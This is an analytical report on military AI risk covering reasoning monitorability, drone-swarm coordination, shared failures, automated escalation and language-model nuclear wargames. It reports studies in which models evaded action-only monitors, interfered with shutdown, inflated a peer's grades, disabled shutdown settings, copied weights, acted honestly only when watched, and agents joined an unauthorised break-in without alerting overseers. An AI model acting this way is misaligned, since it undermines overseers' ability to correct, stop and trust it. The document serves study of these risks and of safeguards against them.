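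Robots that plan in words appear to have a safety advantage over other learning robots, because a person or another program can read the plan before the robot acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives reasons to expect this advantage to shrink. The latest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the researchers asked for these behaviours, the tests measure what models can do and provide little evidence of what they would do unasked. The institute adds that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

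For a military robot, this means a harmless-looking plan is weaker evidence of a harmless action than it used to be. A model might write "move to the north side for a better view" when moving there would make the robot lose radio contact. An inspector could catch this by comparing the robot's plans with its actions over many missions, but she could learn little from a single plan.

### Small computers and distant models

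Most armed drones cannot run a leading AI model on board, and the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was far too small for one. A language model with 8 billion adjustable values, each stored in four bits, takes up 4 gigabytes and could fit on such a computer. A model with a trillion would take up 500 gigabytes and need far more expensive hardware. Small models are improving, but they are worse than large ones at making long plans and writing code, the abilities that matter most for evading control.

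A drone could instead send its images to a model in a data centre, but the model would lose control of the drone whenever jamming broke the radio link. A cheap attack drone also flies for only minutes, which leaves the model little time to carry out a plan to avoid shutdown. The evidence from robot dogs and computer agents therefore has very little bearing on the drones that now do most of the killing in Ukraine.

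It applies better to large ground vehicles, ships and robots that stay at a post for weeks, because these have room for powerful computers and a longer task to protect. It applies best to command software. A general-purpose model at headquarters could direct a thousand simple drones that can only follow coordinates. If the model misread an order or pursued an unintended aim, every drone could follow its instructions correctly and still attack the wrong people. The army could stop further attacks by disconnecting one system, if someone noticed in time and the drones already in the air could still receive a recall.

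Barez recommends safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arm cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. DeepMind has released a test of whether robot models refuse harmful requests disguised as normal ones, though resisting manipulation by outsiders is only part of safety. A weapon cannot keep away from all people, since it may be meant to attack some of them, but engineers can still give it a fixed area, a time limit and a weapon lock that the general-purpose model cannot change. A physical cut-off can itself be dangerous, because a drone carrying explosives will fall if it loses power over a city.

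### Plausibility of the route

An incident is likely if armies soon let general-purpose models direct armed robots. The most probable cause is a model misreading an order or a camera image, and models have already made harmless versions of these mistakes in tests. An armed robot deliberately working around a stop order is less likely, but it can't be ruled out, because an unarmed robot dog has interfered with its own shutdown. No one has yet shown an armed robot doing this, and a simple lock outside the model's reach would block the method the robot dog used.

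A sustained campaign against humans would most plausibly come from command software that kept sending correctly functioning weapons to the wrong places while its reports looked normal. No one has seen this happen in service or reproduced it in a test with weapons. It would become more credible if armies gave one model control over targets, tasks and reports, because officers would then be checking the model's work using information from the model itself.

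A lasting loss of human control is unlikely to start with the models inside individual robots, because those robots depend on people for communication links, fuel and repairs. General-purpose models can plan, write software and break into computer systems, which removes one of the obstacles that made this outcome so implausible for learned combat policies. Whether such a model could stop an army from regaining control of its robots would depend mainly on how many other machines and supply systems the model could reach.

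## Coordination among robots on the same side

Jamming can cut off a model at headquarters that directs a thousand drones, and a missile can destroy it, so armies also want robots that coordinate directly with one another. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, wrote for the US Army's research laboratory that battlefield robots would have to organise themselves to a significant degree. They expected that people could directly control so many machines only in limited cases, such as deciding whether to take a specific destructive action. But one robot's mistake can spread to all the others over the links they use to share information.

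### How a swarm decides without a leader

Simple local rules can keep a group together. In 1987 the computer animator Craig Reynolds simulated a flock of birds in which each bird reacted only to those nearby. Each bird steered away from neighbours that were too close, matched the average speed and direction of the birds around it, and moved toward the middle of that nearby group. No bird led the flock or had information about its overall shape. Engineers use similar rules to keep drones in formation without collisions.

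A group can also agree on a number by repeated averaging. Suppose drones A, B and C are looking for a radar truck on a road, and A and C can each exchange messages only with B. Their initial estimates of the truck's distance from a bridge are 1,000, 1,300 and 1,900 metres. In each round, every drone moves its estimate a third of the way toward each neighbour's, replacing its estimate x with x + ⅓ Σ(y − x), where the sum runs over its neighbours' estimates y. The estimates become 1,100, 1,400 and 1,700 after one round and 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 after two. They converge on 1,400, the average of the original three, although A and C never communicate directly.

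This method cannot correct for a robot that gets stuck on one value. If C's software freezes and keeps broadcasting 1,900 regardless of what it receives, A and B will gradually move to 1,900 as well.

The drones can divide up targets by auction. Suppose they have found a gun and a supply lorry as well as the radar truck, and that their flight times to each target, in minutes, are as follows.

| | Radar truck | Gun | Supply lorry |
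|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In the simplest auction, the drone with the shortest flight time wins its target, and the others bid for what is left. Drone A takes the radar truck (2 minutes), C takes the gun (4 minutes) and B is left with the lorry (8 minutes). Their flight times total 14 minutes, compared with 11 for the best possible assignment.

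An auction method that the mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas devised in 1979 finds the better assignment by giving each target a penalty, measured in minutes and starting at zero. Each drone chooses the target with the lowest total of flight time and penalty. It then raises that target's penalty until the total is 0.1 minutes higher than the total for its second choice.

1. A chooses the radar truck. Its second choice is the gun, at 3 minutes, so it raises the truck's price to 1.1.
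2. For B, the truck now costs 3 + 1.1 = 4.1, which is still better than 7 for the gun. B outbids A and raises the truck's price to 4.1.
3. For A, the truck now costs 6.1 and the gun only 3. A takes the gun and raises its price to 3.1.
4. For C, the truck costs 9.1, the gun 7.1 and the lorry 5. C takes the lorry, and nobody outbids it.

The flights now take 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 minutes. Bertsekas's method guarantees that the total exceeds the shortest possible one by at most the extra 0.1 for each drone, or 0.3 minutes here. Since all the flight times are whole minutes, 11 must be the shortest possible total.

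The drones can run the auction without an auctioneer. Each can keep a list of the highest bid it has received for every target and pass the list to its neighbours until all the lists match. If an enemy shoots B down, the others stop receiving its messages and can reopen the bidding for the radar truck.

The auction assigns drones to targets, but it does not check whether a target is legitimate. If the supply lorry were really a school bus, the auction would assign a drone to attack it in the same way.

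### What swarms have done by late 2026

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), from a Ukrainian defence news site, reserves the word "swarm" for drones that share information, reassign tasks and adapt to losses with limited human control. Russia launches hundreds of Shahed-type attack drones at once, but they generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets in flight. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which sent 117 drones against Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, was not a swarm attack either, because people had worked out the coordination during 18 months of planning.

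Ukraine has used small groups of drones that coordinate with each other. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. In a typical attack, one drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route, and the others determine when to drop their bombs. The drones can work out the order of attack and adjust if a battery runs low. An officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight together, and tests had involved up to 25. The system needs three people instead of nine.

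It is less clear than the headline suggests how much of this the machines do by themselves. Swarmer's chief executive said that an operator marks a search area and commands the drones to attack once they have located the target. He may have meant that the operator sees the target before giving the command, or that the operator gives it in advance. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision. They develop such systems, so they know them well but also have a commercial interest in reassuring buyers. They report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many of which probably involved little coordination.

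The newest frontline use is mostly to save labour. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator takes manual control of each drone in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its monthly cargo deliveries this way.

Tests have gone further. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an American report, describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm by the drone-software company Auterion. An operator selected five points on the image of a tank and pressed a button, and five drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with dummy bombs. In Oklahoma in June, software from the American company Shield AI reportedly even redistributed targets among drones in flight without human intervention. The claim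 comes from the company's own announcement, relayed in InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026). Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that in November the same software flew the US Air Force's new uncrewed fighters in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range.

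In March, Chinese state television showed the country's Atlas system, which launches drones from a ground vehicle. A research institute of a state-owned electronics company cautioned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat (quoted in Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

In the swarms known from combat, the robots work out their routes, spacing, timing and sometimes roles, while people choose the area and apparently almost always the target. These swarms are also small. Militarnyi notes that neither side in Ukraine has coordinated large numbers of robots in this way.

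### A flaw in every drone at once

A common-cause failure happens when many machines fail together because they share a flaw, an input or an update. Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones past a column of buses, and each drone has a 1 per cent chance of classifying the buses as tanks. If the errors are independent, about ten drones will be wrong per mission, and more than 20 will be wrong less than once in 500 missions. If the errors all come from one flaw in shared software, all 1,000 drones will be wrong in one mission out of 100, and none will be wrong in the other 99. The average is ten wrong drones per mission either way, but only the shared flaw could plausibly cause the whole force to attack the buses.

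A shared flaw is also harder to find. In 50 varied test missions, independent errors would produce about 500 wrong classifications, and engineers would almost certainly notice them. A shared flaw would produce no errors in those missions about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). Adding more drones to each test doesn't help, because a thousand copies of a program processing the same scene amount to one trial.

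Most real fleets would fall between these extremes. Engineers who assess nuclear plants estimate what fraction of a component's failures have a common cause. If that fraction were a tenth for the drones, all 1,000 drones would be wrong in one out of every 1,000 missions, and a busy army might fly 1,000 missions in a year.

Common-cause failures have already happened in military aircraft. In February 2007, a group of US F-22 fighters lost their navigation and much of their communications as they crossed the International Date Line on the way to Japan, because they all carried the same software error. Tests that stayed on one side of the line would have been very unlikely to reveal it. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii, but robots without pilots would have needed another fallback.

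Drones can fail together even without communicating, but coordination increases the risk because robots that work together usually share message formats, maps and target lists. Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy can make unreliable intelligence do harm sooner, and that there may be little chance to correct the intelligence once jamming begins. If analysts wrongly marked a hospital as a barracks, every drone in the swarm could attack it without malfunctioning.

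### One sighting counted four times

A swarm can also become too confident by treating repeated information as new. Suppose the odds that a vehicle is hostile start at 1 to 100. Drone A then sees something that would be five times as likely if the vehicle were hostile as if it were not. Under Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence, A multiplies the odds by five to get 5 to 100, a probability of about 5 per cent.

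A sends this conclusion to three other drones, and each reports back that it now has evidence of a hostile vehicle. If A treats the three reports as new sightings, it multiplies the odds by five again for each one. The odds become 625 to 100, a probability of about 86 per cent. A swarm ordered to attack at 80 per cent would then fire because of one weak sighting, and its records would appear to show that four drones agreed.

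Four independent sightings would justify 86 per cent, so the drones can't just ignore one another. The usual remedy is to label each original sighting and count it only once. This is harder when jamming keeps breaking the links, because a drone may receive only a summary of what others have concluded. Engineers can then combine the reports with methods that allow for unknown overlap, but these methods make less use of independent evidence.

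Labels also don't solve the problem that robots with the same vision software tend to make the same mistakes. If four drones with that software photograph a tractor from the same side, they produce four separately labelled sightings. But whatever made the tractor look like a tank to one will probably do so to the others, so the four pictures may be worth little more than one. Kott and Stump anticipated that robots would receive mistaken observations and conclusions from other robots, as well as deliberate deception, and would often be unsure how far to trust a source.

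### Group behaviour that nobody programmed

Rules that seem reasonable for individual robots can produce group behaviour their programmers did not intend. Suppose an army programs each drone to consider joining an attack when a neighbour opens fire, and drones join 10 per cent of the time. One drone then fires on a bus by mistake. If each drone has five neighbours in range, each attack draws in an average of 0.5 more drones, and an average of two drones will attack in all, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With nine neighbours, each attack draws in an average of 0.9 more, and the expected total rises to ten. With 20, each attack draws in an average of two more, and the attack can spread until no drones are left to join.

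The same rule could therefore pass a test with six drones and fail in a swarm of 100. This is a practical reason for Colijn and Podar's warning that testing cannot fully anticipate emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that no member shows alone. Scale has already caused a harmless problem for Swarmer's drones, which Cherevko reports at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. The number of pairs that might exchange messages rises from three among three drones to 300 among 25 and 4,950 among 100.

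Learning can produce more elaborate group behaviour. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. The agents were not rewarded for using objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of a box across the floor, which the researchers had not realised their simulator allowed.

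The experiment is now old, but it shows how little a designer may foresee when several learners train together. The simulated fighters that developed tactics for a shared team reward are a more recent military example. In both cases, the learners found unexpected ways to pursue the goal they were rewarded for. The hiders kept hiding, and nothing suggests that either team acquired an aim that nobody had rewarded. A single learner can acquire such an aim, however, and training in a team does not prevent it.

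In *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, Klare cites a 2014 report in which Scharre imagined swarms that "vote" on how to attack. Klare fears that such a swarm might keep fighting despite its instruction to return to base, or even fire on its own side. The worry about unplanned tactics is well founded, but Klare doesn't explain how a swarm would go from inventing a tactic to disobeying an instruction. A vote can choose only among the options the software offers. If the return-home rule is in each drone's autopilot, outside the software that counts votes, the swarm cannot change it by voting. His fear would be more realistic if engineers trained a single AI model to control everything the drones did, including their response to a recall.

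### Models that protect other models

General-purpose models have worked against human instructions on behalf of other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, is the study Rogelberg reported, in which models resisted deleting another model. They tested eight leading models in office tasks at a fictional AI company. Each model found records of its past work with another AI, the "peer", which had been a good, mixed or bad partner depending on the test. The model then received a routine task that, if done as instructed, would lead to the peer's shutdown.

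In one task, the model marked 20 of the peer's answers, which were poor enough to fail, and the company would retire the peer if it failed. In another version, the model could also edit the file that controlled the shutdown. In a third task, the model had to move only recently updated files off a server that was about to close, but the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a model, were in an older file. Nobody told the models to protect the peer. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes these set-ups in detail.

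All eight models protected a peer at least some of the time, whether by raising its marks, switching off the shutdown setting, copying its weights to another server or behaving honestly only when they expected monitoring. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when a peer was present, compared with 1 per cent when alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that the shutdown was unethical.

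The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in five models, which generally protected good partners more than bad ones. The exact rates are less reliable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published figures by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different results when they reran the model. The replication's write-up gives the sample size as 50 runs in one place and 100 in another. With 50 runs, a measured rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

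The replication also weakens the most alarming interpretation, that the models are loyal to other machines. Researchers replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score, and the four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague. Potter and colleagues listed possible causes including role-playing, patterns learned from human writing, safety training that had made the models too wary of harm, and a real preference for preservation. *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, adds that the behaviour does not imply sentience or friendship.

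The tests were also artificial. The fictional company, OpenBrain, has the same name as the leading company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over, so a model could have mistaken the task for a story. But Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied weights even when the researchers ran it in software that companies use for real work. Confusion also does not explain all of the misaligned behaviour. In 99 per cent of the replication's misaligned runs with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the written reasoning included both an acknowledgement of a conflict with the instructions and a justification for going ahead.

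These experiments show one model protecting another that did nothing in return. Many models cooperated in a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. The agents had built a message board and used it to help one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI to the unauthorised coordination, and none did. One agent noted that the break-in was outside its assignment but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the behaviour of the drones that join an attack because a neighbour has fired.

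Nobody has published a similar test with military robots. The closest parallel would be an army that used a general-purpose model to score its drones after a bad mission and decide which to ground. If the model inflated a faulty drone's score, commanders would keep flying it, and they might not learn that the score was wrong until the drone killed someone.

### How coordination can make robots safer

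Several robots can catch a mistake that one would miss. If three drones each have an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking a bus for a tank, a majority of them will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If the swarm attacks only when all three agree, the chance of a wrongful attack falls to one in a million. But this swarm would also hold fire on about 3 per cent of real tanks, if the drones miss a tank as often as they mistake a bus for one. Most armies could accept that where civilians are nearby.

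Shared flaws limit the benefit. If a tenth of each drone's errors have a common cause, the majority will be wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time instead of 0.03 per cent. Adding more drones with the same software cannot reduce the rate below 0.1 per cent, because they all have the same flaw.

Using varied software addresses this problem directly. The Space Shuttle carried four computers that ran the same flight software and checked one another. A fifth carried a separately written backup program in case the main one had a flaw. An army could similarly require agreement between a camera and a heat sensor whose software was written by different teams. Mixing robots with different learned personalities, as Thomas Hamilton proposed, would have some of the same effect.

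However, separate teams do not make fully independent mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs were difficult for everyone. Different vision systems would probably also fail on the same difficult images, such as a bus half hidden by smoke.

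Another weakness of using one general-purpose model to check another is that the checker may protect the model it is checking. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding each model's identity from the one that supervises it. This is easy to do and would remove one cue, but the replication suggests that models also protect human colleagues, so hiding that the peer is an AI may not be enough. A simple program that only counts wrongful identifications would not protect the model it checks.

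Communication between robots can also help people keep control, because one robot could relay an order to stop to the others. In Shield AI's Oklahoma test, one drone flew high and relayed new orders to others when jamming blocked the direct signal from the ground.

The argument for coordination is strong when robots use it to veto attacks, but much weaker when they use it to start them. If one drone can stop the group's attack when its confidence is low, most faults will result in a missed target. Accidents will get worse as the swarm grows, however, if one drone's high confidence can make the others join an attack.

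### Shared error and shared intent

A large accident caused by a shared error is plausible, and it becomes likely if armies put hundreds of similar autonomous weapons into the air at once. Shared flaws have disabled groups of military aircraft in service, and armed drones already fly with copies of the same targeting software, but there is no confirmed case of such a flaw making many weapons attack the wrong people together. Engineers understand well how robots can count the same evidence twice, but nobody has publicly traced a killing by a swarm to this problem. The idea that robots could join one another's attacks in a runaway process is so far only an argument.

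Most accidents of this kind would be single incidents, though a very large one could kill hundreds of people in minutes. The attacks would continue only if the owners kept launching the swarm, perhaps because commanders took the drones' agreement with one another as evidence that the targets were real. A shared error would not in itself make robots resist a recall, so it is very unlikely to lead to a lasting loss of human control.

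Shared intent would require robots to adopt a common aim against their commanders' wishes and help one another pursue it. The auctions and movement rules in today's swarms cannot produce this behavior, because they cannot represent a commander's wishes or plan around them. General-purpose models have shown parts of this behavior in tests and on computer networks, but not in robots. The danger would grow if armies gave each large robot its own general-purpose model and let the models exchange free-form messages that people did not read.

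## Escalation between opposing robot forces

Opposing armies' robots could start a war that neither government wants, even if every robot works as designed. Each army's rules for when its robots shoot back would be reasonable on their own, but nobody would have tested how the two sets of rules interact. Trading programs have caused similar accidents in stock markets. No known war has started this way, and drones and missiles move far more slowly than share prices. Fighting between robots could still escalate before the people in charge could stop it and, at worst, lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

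### A border incident in six minutes

Suppose a river separates two countries, East and West. Both governments want peace, but they guard the river with armed drones and automated guns. Because they fear a surprise attack, they have removed the human veto over the weapons' first few responses. One morning, jamming disrupts a western drone's navigation.

| Time | What happens | The rule behind it |
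|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The western drone drifts across the river | None |
| 5 seconds | An eastern gun shoots it down | East: shoot down any drone that crosses the river |
| 15 seconds | Two other western drones destroy the gun and kill two soldiers beside it | West: destroy any weapon that fires on a western drone |
| 1 minute | East launches 20 attack drones at the western drones' base, 5 kilometres away | East: if an attack kills soldiers, strike the base it came from |
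| 4 minutes | The eastern drones hit the base and a farmhouse next to it | The same eastern rule |
| 5 minutes | West fires rockets at every eastern launch site within 30 kilometres | West: if a base comes under attack, destroy all launchers in range |
| 6 minutes | The rockets land, some of them in a town | The same western rule |

An eastern duty officer receives an alert when the gun stops responding. She studies the recordings for two minutes and then calls a general, who reaches the defence minister eight minutes after the drone crossed the river. By then the rockets have landed. The minister doesn't know about the jamming, so to him West seems to have tested the border, killed two soldiers and bombarded a town. His western counterpart sees a lost drone, a wrecked base and a dead farming family.

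If East had required an officer's approval before any strike on a base, the incident might have ended after 15 seconds with two deaths. Commanders on both sides had approved the rules to deter an invasion, but none of them meant to attack a town that morning.

Scharre's *Army of None* describes a real pair of rules like the first two in the table. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan sent a fighter jet to intercept it and later announced that it would shoot down any drone entering its territory, a more aggressive rule than it applied to crewed aircraft. China replied that it would treat an attack on its drones as an act of war and strike back. People would have had to carry out both threats, so they would have had time to reconsider.

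### The flash crash

Scharre calls a runaway exchange between automated forces a "flash war", after the flash crash in American markets on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. that day, a fund manager in Kansas began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked a major share index. The fund's program sold them in batches, with a target of 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute. It was not programmed to consider the price or to spread the sale over a set period.

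High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program that had set off the selling sold faster, exactly as instructed, and gave the traders more to resell. In one 14-second period the traders exchanged 27,000 contracts. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes and pulled other markets down. Some trades that day went through at a penny and others at $100,000.

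Another of Scharre's examples, a price war between two booksellers on Amazon, shows the arithmetic of such a process more clearly. Once a day, one seller's program set its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its own price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together, the two changes multiplied both prices by about 1.268 each day, a rise of about 27 per cent, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million.

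Retaliation can grow in the same way. If West answers every ten attacks with nine, and East answers every ten with 13, each full round multiplies the number of attacks by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. After ten rounds there are almost five times as many attacks, even though West always answers with fewer attacks than it receives. If East answered every ten with 11, the product would be 0.99 and the fighting would slowly die out. West cannot learn which will happen by testing its own robots, because the outcome also depends on East's rate of retaliation, which East keeps secret.

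A third party could start the process deliberately. Years after the crash, the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao admitted manipulating the same market that day with software that placed large orders and cancelled them before they went through. Scharre thinks this may have made the crash worse but was not its sole cause. Similarly, a terrorist group that knew East's first rule could fly a captured western drone across the river to trigger the guns.

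### What markets have and enemies lack

The crash ended at 2:45:28 p.m., when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices recovered quickly, and the exchanges later cancelled tens of thousands of trades. Regulators have since added circuit breakers for individual shares, which stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays too far from its recent average for more than 15 seconds. They tripped more than 1,200 times on one day in August 2015.

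A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, but no equivalent body can halt two opposing robot forces, and deaths cannot be undone. Governments have not even agreed on general principles for military AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a list of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will limit themselves less.

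The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed a military circuit breaker that would automatically restrict AI systems once a conflict passed a set intensity. An army that paused alone would risk being hit while it waited, and an enemy might trigger the pause on purpose. Limiting retaliation would be safer than pausing everything. For example, West could let its robots shoot down incoming drones without limit but make only ten attacks across the river before an officer had to approve more. After those ten, East's robots would have no more automatic attacks to answer, whatever East's rules were.

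Wars are also slowed by the time weapons and troops take to travel. Bradford Tousley, then a director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Scharre that automated trading was a "great analogy" for the problems of military automation, but he was not worried about a flash war because even a hypersonic weapon takes about 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. Scharre largely accepts this argument. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he estimated that an exchange of missile salvos would take several hours and that even a lightning ground invasion would take days. Both men make an exception for cyberspace, where attacks can do damage in seconds or less.

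Escalation should slow down as it spreads away from the border, which gives people their best chance to stop it. Drones that face each other across a river can exchange fire in seconds, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to reach a target 50 kilometres away. Leaders far from the border are therefore better protected than the soldiers stationed there. Each side also has a limited number of weapons in position, and once it has fired them, somebody has to decide whether to send more.

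Leaders may also find it easier to forgive the loss of a robot than the death of a pilot. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it soon after the United States protested. Pakistan, Israel, Syria and Turkey have all shot down drones over territory they controlled without starting a wider war. But it is also easier to fire the first shot when the target has no crew on board, as Japan's stricter rule for drones shows, and later shots may kill people.

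Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of new technology, told Scharre that she worried less about individual robots than about networks of them. She gave the example of the India-Pakistan border, where each side might permit its patrols to escalate in self-defence and link those permissions to other weapons. In the river incident, too, most of the deaths occurred because a clash between a few robots set off drone and rocket attacks several kilometres away. The first two responses had done limited damage.

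### Language models in wargames

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied escalation by having five language models, including GPT-4, lead imaginary countries. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose an action from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention, and neither player saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

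At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack, which could destroy a country, occurred in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit.

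A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, two of them by accident. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating one to three steps further than intended, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 once ordered nuclear strikes it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. This is the closest the experiment comes to the river incident. At a 10 per cent risk per action, a crisis with ten nuclear-level actions would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accidental escalation.

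The game's rules probably account for much of the models' aggression, because they made escalation a good strategy. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count toward winning or losing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed that incentive by asking single questions with no score. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists, varying the country and the wording. Each question was asked five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

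The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in almost half of games that long. That is still far below 95 per cent, so the scoring and the pressure of a live opponent probably explain much of the remaining difference.

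Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked the same question twice could therefore get a nuclear threat and then a call for restraint. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent).

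Prompt wording can make models escalate more or less. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation. But the study also counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation, so it is weak evidence about shooting.

One objection to all these experiments is that a model may behave differently in a text game than in a weapon in service. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, notes that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Some of them also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, as Jensen and colleagues report. Payne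 partly accepts this objection. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that models already advise human strategists.

The wargames are therefore very weak evidence of how border drones would behave, because the drones would follow fixed rules or narrow learned policies. They are more relevant to decisions made during the pause that distance creates. The eastern minister, with 20 minutes before the next salvo, might ask a model for options. If the model never suggested a concession, the minister could miss the best chance to stop. This outcome is not inevitable. In the benchmark, which listed "no escalation" as one of five options, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 58 per cent of the time.

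### Automated retaliation without an end

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) extends the flash war into a scenario in which almost everyone could die. In this scenario, robots make countries more self-sufficient, so governments trade less and have less to lose from a war. Millions of drones come to defend borders, controlled almost entirely by AI systems because people cannot coordinate so many. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening their "red lines" and programming them directly into the fleets.

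The automated rules start out narrow, but the counterattacks they trigger are excessive. Each violation sets off a response that crosses a more serious red line. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult and look weak to their own citizens. The machines keep fighting as people on both sides die, until the conflict becomes a global war.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to prevent rather than a forecast. The political part is the most convincing, because leaders do make threats they later find humiliating to withdraw. It is much less clear why every government would stick to its red lines while its own population was dying, since looking weak would then be a minor concern. The drones would also need constant resupply.

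### From a border clash to nuclear war

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions within a few years. They doubt that autonomous weapons alone will soon cause one, but they see a much higher potential for catastrophe when military AI interacts with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons could kill that many people without a long robot war. The paper covers AI used within, around and against nuclear forces.

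Robots could start a nuclear war without access to nuclear weapons. Suppose one of the western rockets had destroyed a radar that East also used to watch for nuclear missiles. East's leaders would lose part of their warning system in the middle of an attack they didn't understand, and they might fear that West was about to destroy their missiles on the ground. Some nuclear strategies call for launching before the missiles can be destroyed, which leaves minutes to decide. In this scenario, frightened people would start the nuclear war with no further action by the robots.

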